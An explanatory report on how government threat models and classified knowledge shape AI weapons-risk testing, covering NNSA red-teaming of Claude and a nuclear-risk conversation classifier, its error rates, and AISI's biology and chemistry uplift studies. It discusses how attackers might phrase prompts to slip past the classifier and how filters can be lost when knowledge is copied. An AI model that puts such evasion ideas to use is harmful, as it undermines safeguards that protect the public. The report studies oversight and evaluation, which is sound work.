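# Classified knowledge in governments' AI threat models

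## What governments know about attackers that AI developers do not

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test whether advanced AI models could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Each test depends on a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm with an AI system, by what steps, and which step the system would make easier. Companies and academics build threat models largely from published material. Governments can add what their intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories know, much of which is classified, so only people with a security clearance and a need to know may lawfully see it. This can make a threat model more accurate, but most of the people affected by the result, including the company that made the AI model, cannot examine the reasons for it.

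Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government renamed it in February 2025 in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, does its chemical and biological work at Porton Down. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, collects and analyses communications. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, advises the country on defending its computer systems.

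The American counterpart of AISI is a testing centre at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by late October 2026 it was called CAISSI. The centre chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings together agencies and national laboratories. NIST announced the taskforce in November 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and protects national security computer systems, and its Super Intelligence Security Center works with industry. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after nuclear weapons and has tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks.

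### From a threat model to a test score

The research organisation SaferAI has published a detailed method for estimating AI risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start by choosing an actor, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, their categories allowed 560 combinations, so they kept the ones that past incidents and common sense supported. A hobbyist hacker, for instance, will not usually attack a well-guarded defence target. For each remaining scenario, they estimate how many actors would try it, how many attempts each would make in a year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage if the whole attack works. They make these estimates first for attackers with little or no AI, as a baseline, and again for attackers who have it, then take the difference as the risk that AI adds.

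A threat model has to describe an actor in more detail than a label such as "terrorist group" provides. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an actor by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trained chemist working alone for two years and a rich criminal gang with no chemist need different kinds of help, so an AI model that is useless to one may be valuable to the other.

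Once the steps are written down, evaluators can look for tests that resemble them. Murray and colleagues match each step to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI models. They then ask specialists how likely the attacker would be to get through the step if a given task were the hardest the model could solve. Evaluators can use the answers to convert a test score into a probability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works in a similar order. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, its cyber team identifies harmful scenarios with NCSC and other security partners, defines what an AI model would need to do in each, considers how expert the user would need to be, and then builds tests. It had more than 80 automated cyber tests when it wrote the agenda. It also has specialists question the models directly, because automated tests often miss what a sophisticated attacker could get out of a model.

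Whether a score indicates danger depends on uplift, meaning how much the AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses open documents, search engines and ordinary software as the comparison. An uplift study gives the AI model to one group of people but not to another, and compares how they do. Developers write their danger thresholds in terms of uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold as "material uplift" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The same company's cyber threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor".

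Each of those phrases assumes a threat model, which could be wrong. If the people actually trying to make a chemical weapon include someone with a doctorate, a trial on novices doesn't measure how much AI would help that person. Draft guidance from NIST in January 2025 states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone", because they also depend on attackers' motives, resources and constraints and on society's defences. An AI company has little means of observing most of these.

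### Four things a security agency can add

The most obvious kind of classified knowledge is what a government knows about real attackers: their aims, skills, resources and past failures. It comes from intercepted messages, informants, arrests and investigations of earlier attacks. Similarly, a neighbourhood police officer knows which local burglars can pick a lock and which only try door handles, but a locksmith does not. In a threat model, this knowledge helps estimate how many actors there are and how far each could get without AI. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that US agencies send AI companies profiles of threat actors, analysis linking attacks to particular adversaries, and intelligence on software flaws that are not yet public, which suggests that the companies lack such information.

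Weapons and defence programmes also produce technical results, including records of what failed. Scientific journals report fewer failures because researchers mostly publish what worked. Someone with the programmes' records can tell whether an AI model's instructions would succeed or waste a year of the attacker's time. An AI company may be unable to tell if none of its staff has ever worked on the weapon, because flawed instructions can still look confident and well organised.

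Governments also know their own weak points. They may know which substances a detector misses, or which hospital networks run software with an unpatched flaw. Studying attackers would not reveal these weaknesses. Knowing them matters most for assessing the later steps of an attack, when the attacker already has a weapon or a way in and success depends on whether the defences hold.

Governments can also provide a place to test AI models for dangerous knowledge and the legal right to do so. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that a person who obtains nuclear secrets by prompting an AI model could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, although it adds that the use of AI may raise new legal questions. This risk gives companies a legal reason not to test how dangerous their models' answers are.

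Knowing about attackers does not make a security agency a good judge of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most of the critical expertise for an AI-related security crisis sits outside government, and that teams at CAISI and the national laboratories are typically small and overextended. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that a handful of companies hold the technical knowledge of advanced AI, but that the private sector lacks national security expertise. An analyst may know a great deal about a group but very little about what a new model could do for it. Companies can also see how people use their models, and AISI hopes to study such usage data with developers and the police. A threat model built wholly in secret would lack this evidence from companies.

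### The categories of secrecy and the reasons for them

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the main American rules on classified information. Officials mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". To see any of it, a person must pass an eligibility check and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The executive branch must also have decided that the person needs that particular information for an authorised government function, a condition called "need to know".

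Britain classifies government information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) requires progressively stricter vetting for regular access to the upper two levels, and the information must stay on secure networks with dedicated equipment. The policy balances need to know against a "need-to-share", so that officials can give more people access when that is useful.

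The American classification order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if combining them reveals something new that meets the tests for secrecy. This matters a good deal for threat models, which are more or less compilations of this kind. A threat model that combines a description of a group, a list of the steps in an attack and a report on a weak defence could be Secret even if each of those is public.

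The Atomic Energy Act has a separate legal category, Restricted Data, for information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the material for them. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) stresses that it need not come from government research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the Energy Department decides whether it is. But if private people generated the information without a government contract, only the Energy Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can classify it, and must do so in writing. It is hard to say how these rules would apply to a paragraph that a company's chatbot has just generated.

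Restricted Data is also harder to access and slower to become public. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) shows that staff at civilian agencies need a "Q" clearance to see Restricted Data classified Secret or Top Secret, and that the documents never become public automatically with age. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids people with access from confirming the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in open literature, because confirmation can do more harm than the original publication. The same reasoning applies to AI testing, because a cleared scientist who tells a company that its model got a bomb component right reveals information about bombs.

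Controlled information ranks below all of this. It is not classified, but officials may share it only with approved recipients. The United States calls it controlled unclassified information, which the National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines as information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or holds, and that a law or policy requires or allows an agency to protect. An agency can give it to a company under a written agreement, without security clearances, but the company still cannot publish it.

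Governments have three main reasons for keeping a threat model secret. They want to protect sources, because a note that a group failed at a certain stage of its work may identify the one person who could have reported it. They want to avoid helping attackers, who could use a careful account of which step defeats most people to decide where to focus their effort. They also want to hide gaps in their defences until someone closes them. These are all serious reasons, and the American order on classification accordingly allows officials to classify information about intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of important systems. It forbids them to classify anything in order to conceal errors or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders have to trust that they comply.

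### Who cannot see the result

Secrecy limits challenge, which in this report means review by people who did not build a threat model but can see enough of it to find its errors. Secrecy may exclude four groups of reviewers, each with something different to offer.

AI developers know their models best and have to fix them. A developer that is told only that its model failed a test may block too much or block the wrong thing.

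Allied institutes could repeat the work, but governments restrict how they share secrets with each other. American agencies can pass them abroad only on specified legal authority or with the consent of the agency that produced them, and the Cabinet Office tells British officials to apply the need-to-know rule strictly to information from foreign partners. AISI could therefore hold an American finding that it is not allowed to explain to a third country's institute.

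Outside experts, such as university virologists or independent security researchers, may know more about one step of an attack than anyone in government, but wanting to check the government's figures does not give them a need to know. The American order has a procedure for "classification challenges", but only people who already have lawful access to the information can use it, and it settles whether the information should be secret, not whether it is correct.

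Threat models also affect the public, which bears the risk if they are too relaxed and loses useful technology if they are too strict. Americans can ask for a declassification review and appeal if the request is unsuccessful. ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, reports in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the final appeals panel had over 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that it cannot publish its full methods and objectives. It also leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, where AI could help with research that has both beneficial and harmful uses.

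### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cyberattack has four steps. The attackers must get into a network (chance of success 0.5), write a damaging program (0.2), get it past the network's monitoring (0.05) and set it off (0.5). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have worked, so the chance of the whole attack succeeding is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one in 400. If an AI model raises the chance of writing the program from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance of the whole attack rises to 0.0075, or three in 400.

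An intelligence agency, however, has learned that the group has a contact inside the company that does the monitoring. The agency puts the group's chance of getting past the monitoring at 0.4.

| Chance of getting past the monitoring | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI | Ratio | Absolute increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (public estimate) | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 (secret estimate) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.04 |

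The developer runs an uplift test on program-writing and finds a threefold improvement. This result is the same under the public and secret estimates of the chance of getting past the monitoring, because that chance appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels out. The absolute increase does depend on it, and is eight times larger under the secret estimate. With 100 attempts a year, AI would add an average of 0.5 successful attacks under the public estimate and four under the secret one. If the government's limit were one extra successful attack a year, the same model with the same test score would pass under the public estimate and fail under the secret one.

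The secret figure would also change the choice of tests. Under the public estimate, monitoring is by far the hardest obstacle, so a sensible evaluator would mostly test whether the model helps attackers evade it. Under the secret estimate, writing the program is the hardest step, so the evaluator would focus on whether the model helps with that instead.

Intelligence can also make an AI model look safer. If the agency knew that the group had almost no chance of evading the monitoring, and put that chance at 0.005, the threefold uplift would add only 0.0005. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview might add, and this published estimate also changes with the assumed baseline. The paper also warns that AI systems working on their own could launch far more attempts than human attackers do, which would multiply any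 error in the estimated chance of success.

But the 0.4 may be wrong, perhaps because it rests on one informant who exaggerates or because the contact lost the job last month. In a small experiment, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probability estimates, along with the written reasons for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer in one field proves little about how often review works, but he had the numbers and the reasoning. An outsider who hears only that the government considers a model too dangerous has neither, and so cannot tell whether the 0.4 is wrong.

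## Nuclear weapons: the US nuclear security agency's tests of Claude

Nuclear weapons are the field where an AI company can do the least without the government. To find out whether its model could help someone design a bomb, a company would have to write realistic questions, work out the right answers and mark the model's attempts against them. Some of those answers would probably meet the legal definition of Restricted Data even if a company physicist derived them from published papers, so the company could create a nuclear secret by writing its own answer sheet. Marking would also be difficult, because uncleared staff can't be sure which answers are right and cleared scientists aren't allowed to confirm them.

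Anthropic let the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) test Claude. NNSA kept most of its findings to itself but gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter for dangerous conversations.

### How the Atomic Energy Act limits testing

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, long before anyone had to ask who is responsible for what a language model writes. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a legal commentary by Zhang and Henderson from Princeton University, examines how the Act might apply. Communicating or receiving Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States, or has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the Act.

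The main precedent is a 1979 case. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government accepted that the science was in the public domain, but argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication. A language model does something similar when it combines scattered papers into one answer, and a good test would ask it to do this. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would treat such an answer as a communication of Restricted Data.

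That may be too confident. The injunction was a preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts. It also concerned a magazine that wanted to publish, whereas a company running a test wants to keep the answers private. But Zhang and Henderson also point out that the judge more or less inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information. By that reasoning, a company that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from AI, as Anthropic had by October 2024, would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

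How a company releases its model could also matter. If anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and extract a nuclear secret from them, the weights themselves might count as Restricted Data. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only those answers would count. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance on testing, because private conversations with officials might work for a few large laboratories but not for the smaller developers catching up with them.

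Companies can still test whether a model helps people find and use public information about weapons. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its testers explored whether the model could give people the information they needed to develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and compared it with traditional search tools. They concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to find obscure public information quickly and explain it to a non-expert. A company can make that comparison without knowing any secrets, but can't use it to check whether the model has got a secret step right, because the correct answer isn't public.

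### From red teaming to a list of warning signs

In April 2024, NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment, trying to make the model produce harmful results. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. The company believed that nobody had put a frontier model (one of the most advanced) into such an environment before. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the tests public that November. The pilot also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

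The secure setting removes much of the legal difficulty. Cleared scientists can ask real questions there, compare the replies with real weapons data and record their findings. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 directed the Energy Department to expand this kind of testing, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified information about threats.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started working on a way to spot dangerous conversations. According to Anthropic's account of the project, NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic's team. Anthropic does not name the level, but the list was presumably unclassified, and perhaps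 controlled information, since the company used it to build software for its commercial service. The account includes none of the indicators.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and benign much as a spam filter sorts email. The company didn't want it to be so strict that the system might refuse to help with a nuclear engineering course, or so lax that the system could help someone build a weapon.

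### How NNSA and Anthropic checked the classifier

NNSA could not share its classified findings, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts, which were invented rather than taken from users. Anthropic generated these from example prompts NNSA provided, producing over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The set included both harmful and benign prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

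In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the error in reverse, and was later corrected to say that the classifier labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

The error rates imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier got 3.8% of all prompts wrong, and every error was a harmful prompt it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. If there were exactly 300 prompts, roughly 219 were harmful and 81 benign. The classifier missed about 11 of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones.

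The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 benign prompts, but one that wrongly flagged 3.6% of such prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. Anthropic also does not report whether the final figures came from new prompts or from prompts it had already used to adjust the classifier. If it reused prompts, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones.

The false-alarm rate matters because real users rarely ask how to make a nuclear weapon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of ten million conversations with a model are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 94.8% of harmful conversations would find about 95 of those attempts. The number of flagged conversations that reviewers have to check would vary greatly with how often the classifier flags harmless ones.

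| Share of benign conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real attempts caught | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | about 360,000 | 95 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | about 1 in 2 |

The published test results are consistent with every row of this table. To show with reasonable confidence that the false-positive rate is as low as 0.001%, testers would need to run about 300,000 benign conversations without any being flagged. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate on the same ten million conversations.

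The 94.8% detection rate is also hard to apply to real attackers. Anthropic built the harmful prompts from NNSA's examples, and someone who wanted to avoid attention would probably write less obvious ones. But designing a weapon takes many questions, which gives the classifier many chances to catch one. If its misses were independent, two harmful questions would both get past it about 0.3% of the time. They probably are not, because a person who finds an innocent-sounding way to ask one question can use it for the next.

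### What happened with real users

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic as an experiment. It did not disclose the percentage, but that figure limits how much the classifier could catch. If Anthropic ran it on one conversation in ten, for example, even a perfect classifier would have only a 10% chance of catching any particular harmful conversation.

The classifier raised no false alarms at first, but when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, reviews several flagged conversations together. With that extra context, it correctly identified these conversations as harmless. Combining the tools is a sensible way to detect rare events, because a first filter that uses little compute can raise some false alarms if a more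 careful second check removes them.

Anthropic also describes one case in which the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers weren't writing for this classifier, but they still meant their prompts to look dangerous. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic, but did not publish how many conversations it had flagged or how many of those flags were right. The number of misses is even harder to establish, because someone would have to read a large sample of the conversations that the classifier let through.

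### What Anthropic could and could not see

NNSA gave Anthropic the indicators, the example prompts and its verdicts on the labels, but withheld most of its findings from a year of red teaming. In the system card (safety report) it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic writes that NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information.

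The list thus lets NNSA share the conclusions of a secret threat model without the reasoning. NNSA presumably has a view of who might seek a nuclear weapon, where they get stuck and what kinds of help would get them past that point. Anthropic can learn from an indicator that a certain kind of question is worrying without learning whether NNSA chose the indicator because a foreign programme once failed at that step, because Claude gave a disturbingly good answer in testing, or out of general caution.

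Anthropic can discover that one of NNSA's indicators is too broad, as it did with the conversations about the news, because it can see the classifier flagging innocent people's conversations. It has no comparable way to discover that an indicator is missing. If NNSA overlooked a route to a weapon, or left it off the list because mentioning it would reveal too much, the classifier would not flag conversations about that route, and nobody at Anthropic would have a reason to look for them. NNSA might recognise the gap if it could read users' conversations, but Anthropic does not share them with NNSA.

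Sharing even this much is risky, because a list of what worries nuclear weapons experts helps anyone who wants to avoid raising their suspicions. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* makes the related point that close work between the laboratories and AI companies can strengthen defence research but also makes any theft of intellectual property more damaging.

### What the system cards disclose

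Anthropic has published no results from NNSA's red teaming, and it states in its May 2025 system card that it does not publish them and runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. It told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In the system card, Anthropic dates the formal partnership from February 2024, but in its account of the classifier it dates the partnership from April, which may be when testing started.

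The same card gives much more detail on biology. Anthropic reports that contracted participants who drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% on average with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it. It also explains how many people took part, how long they had and what score would have worried the company, so a biologist who thinks the test is poor can say why. The card has no comparable detail on the nuclear tests, which leaves a nuclear physicist unable to critique them or even tell whether Claude did well or badly.

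By 2026 nuclear weapons had dropped out of Anthropic's thresholds too. In 2025 its threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model met it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a threshold in almost the same words, but only for chemical and biological weapons. The card's summary of findings covers those weapons and the risks of AI systems acting on their own, and has no entry for nuclear weapons. The threshold doesn't show whether Anthropic considers the nuclear risk low or simply leaves it to the government.

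### Whether information is the obstacle

The classifier's value depends on whether a lack of information is what stops people from building nuclear weapons, and there is a good case that it isn't. A bomb needs fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, and no chatbot can supply that. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) attributes past success in limiting proliferation to the difficulty of getting this material and the visibility of the large plants involved. OpenAI likewise described information as only one of the "ingredients" of proliferation, and judged that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own.

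Secrecy about weapon design has also failed before without AI. Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. They say the government classified his work. Phillips thought the lesson was to guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson nearly agree. They write that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate more on later steps and less on restricting information.

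On the other side of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* warns that language models may soon replace some of the specialists a country has needed to design a bomb and hide the work. The paper simulates a contest between technology that helps proliferators and technology that detects them. In the mildest scenario, AI's contribution levels off. In the most severe, it grows almost exponentially and removes key constraints on proliferation. The simulations show how much the outcome depends on the assumed growth, but they can't establish which assumption is right.

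Much of this disagreement depends on who the attacker is. A lone amateur has almost no chance of getting fissile material, so even a large improvement in design knowledge adds almost nothing to the chance of a working weapon. But expert help could save time for a government that already has enrichment plants, or help it stay hidden. Anthropic's 2025 system card had one threshold for people with basic training and a higher one for state programmes with moderate resources. The public does not know which kind of actor NNSA had in mind when it wrote the indicators. If it was state programmes, a filter on Claude would do little against one that had its own capable model.

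NNSA and Anthropic have defended the work in fairly general terms. Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator at NNSA, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic argues that nuclear conversations are rare but that the stakes are high. That is a reasonable case for using a classifier, which is a small burden compared with the harm from a single nuclear weapon. It is weaker as evidence that Claude gives anyone meaningful uplift, and NNSA and Anthropic keep private the red-teaming results that might settle that question.

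### Other developers and the break with the government

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the classifier. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. It also called the partnership a possible "blueprint" for any AI developer willing to work with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Anthropic named no company that had adopted it, and there is no public confirmation that any has since. An adopter would probably need NNSA's cooperation as well as Anthropic's, because only NNSA can update the list when its view of the threat changes.

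The partnership may have ended. When Anthropic announced that it was joining the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, it listed the nuclear classifier among its "past projects" with the department, though that might mean only that the two had finished building it. A dispute with the Pentagon followed. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) describes how Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and the defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". An NNSA spokesperson said in March 2026 that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

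The outcome of that review is not public. The dispute was still affecting other agencies in June, when *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported its consequences for the signals intelligence agency. In the same month, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. The system might be suitable for testing AI models, but its existence is not evidence that NNSA still tests Claude. Because the testing arrangement was voluntary, a dispute about military contracts, unrelated to the quality of the tests, was enough to put it in doubt.

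The ATOMIC Act, a bill that Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced in Congress in 2026, would have researchers at the Energy Department's national laboratories test the most advanced models for nuclear risks. Deseret News (2026) reports that it would apply to developers that had spent $2 billion on AI in the previous five years or had trained a model with an enormous amount of computing power. The bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A member of Maloy's staff predicted that testing the largest developers would in effect cover the smaller ones, since many smaller models learn from larger models' answers. That seems optimistic, because a smaller developer could copy much of a model's knowledge without copying the filters around it.

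The bill also lists the generation of Restricted Data among the events that would count as an "AI nuclear incident". A company without cleared nuclear experts would have trouble knowing that such an incident had happened, unless the rules let someone at NNSA or a national laboratory confirm it.

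## Chemical and biological weapons: Porton Down and the UK AI Security Institute

The American "born secret" rule for nuclear information has no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons. Scientists publish much of the underlying research because medicine and farming depend on it, and a company can write its own test questions about viruses without creating a legal secret. Outsiders can therefore run the same kinds of experiments as a government and compare the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of its findings on chemistry and biology and kept others private. It partners with Dstl, whose Porton Down site has worked on defence against these weapons for more than a century.

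### What is public about the partnership

The UK government announced the partnership in February 2025, in one sentence of the press release announcing AISI's new name. It said the institute would work with Dstl and other parts of government "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI". In its research agenda that May, AISI listed Dstl among several partners that gave it "deep insight into existing threats". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) mentions only "defence science agencies", which work closely with AISI to monitor developments and build resilience.

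AISI's staffing is a little more revealing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, calls the institute "a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers", which may be a figure of speech. It also reports that the roughly 100 employees come from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement with a September 2026 deadline, says the chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists, and plans to work more closely with the security services over the following year than ever before. The new researcher must pass a Security Check and then Developed Vetting, which Britain requires for regular access to TOP SECRET material. Experience at Dstl is an advantage. Someone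 with that clearance could read a secret Dstl assessment and use it to choose AISI's tests, but the advertisement is not evidence that anyone does.

The public record shows that the partnership exists and roughly what it is for, but not what Dstl has contributed. The press release, the factsheet and the advertisement describe no joint test, shared finding or change that Dstl made to an AISI threat model.

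### What a defence laboratory knows

Published histories of weapons programmes suggest what Dstl could contribute. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 history of the cult's weapons work. They found that the cult's strict hierarchy made the work easier to start and fund but distorted its leaders' judgement of their progress, effects that a threat model listing only the scientific steps would leave out.

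State programmes had different problems. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they depended heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. When Soviet managers moved production to a new plant, they had to send experienced staff along with the documents, and the plant still needed years to get the process working.

If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, an AI model may add little to the risk by giving perfect written instructions, but a lot if it can watch through a camera and correct mistakes. Some staff at a defence laboratory have done comparable work for protective purposes, so they can spot an answer that leaves out something every practitioner knows. They can also test a step under safe conditions, which is a more reliable way to find out whether it works than asking experts.

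Dstl also leads a consortium of laboratories that tries to trace where a biological agent came from, according to the UK government's annual progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). At a recent meeting, the consortium reviewed lessons from the 2018 Salisbury poisonings and the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence laboratory worker sent the letters, and trials on novices do not measure how much AI would help such an attacker.

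Records of past programmes mostly describe trained staff working without AI, often decades ago, so they may be a poor guide to how well a beginner would do with a modern chatbot.

### What AISI has published

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

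To test AI models' knowledge, AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. It had specialists, most of them with doctorates, answer the same questions, and they scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first passed the biology specialists in 2024 and later scored up to 60% higher than them, which works out at about 61%. On biology questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the specialists scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or roughly 83%. By mid-2025 models could also beat specialists at diagnosing problems from photographs of laboratory work.

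AISI also has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) explains the method with a harmless example, planning how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide. A second AI model grades each plan from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by specialists. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail, while a score of 5 or above counts as "feasible". The grader passed 86% of one model's petunia plans. But when human specialists checked a small sample of the passed plans, they marked down more than 70% of them, often because the grader had overlooked the omission of a detail that the rubric required. AISI later confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols for other tasks were feasible, but it does not name the laboratory or say how many protocols it tried.

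AISI had non-experts write protocols for recovering a virus, which means producing it in a laboratory. Some used frontier AI models, while others had only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't necessarily mean almost five times the chance. The increase in the chance depends on how often the internet group succeeded. AISI doesn't give that rate alongside the result, so the rates in the first column here are invented.

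| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI, at 4.7 times the odds | How many times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

All three rows describe substantial help with writing, but they would mean different things in a threat model. In the top row, four in five people still fail with AI, while in the bottom row, half could already succeed without it. If the interval is a conventional 95% one and AISI counted each protocol as an independent result, the study would have needed at least 260 or so protocols to get an interval that narrow.

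AISI has also run studies in which novices do the laboratory work themselves. It reports that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more succeeded more often, but it gives no figures. Without a comparison group, a reader can't tell how many would have succeeded anyway. Heavier use may also not explain the higher success rate, because determined people may both ask more questions and take more care in the lab.

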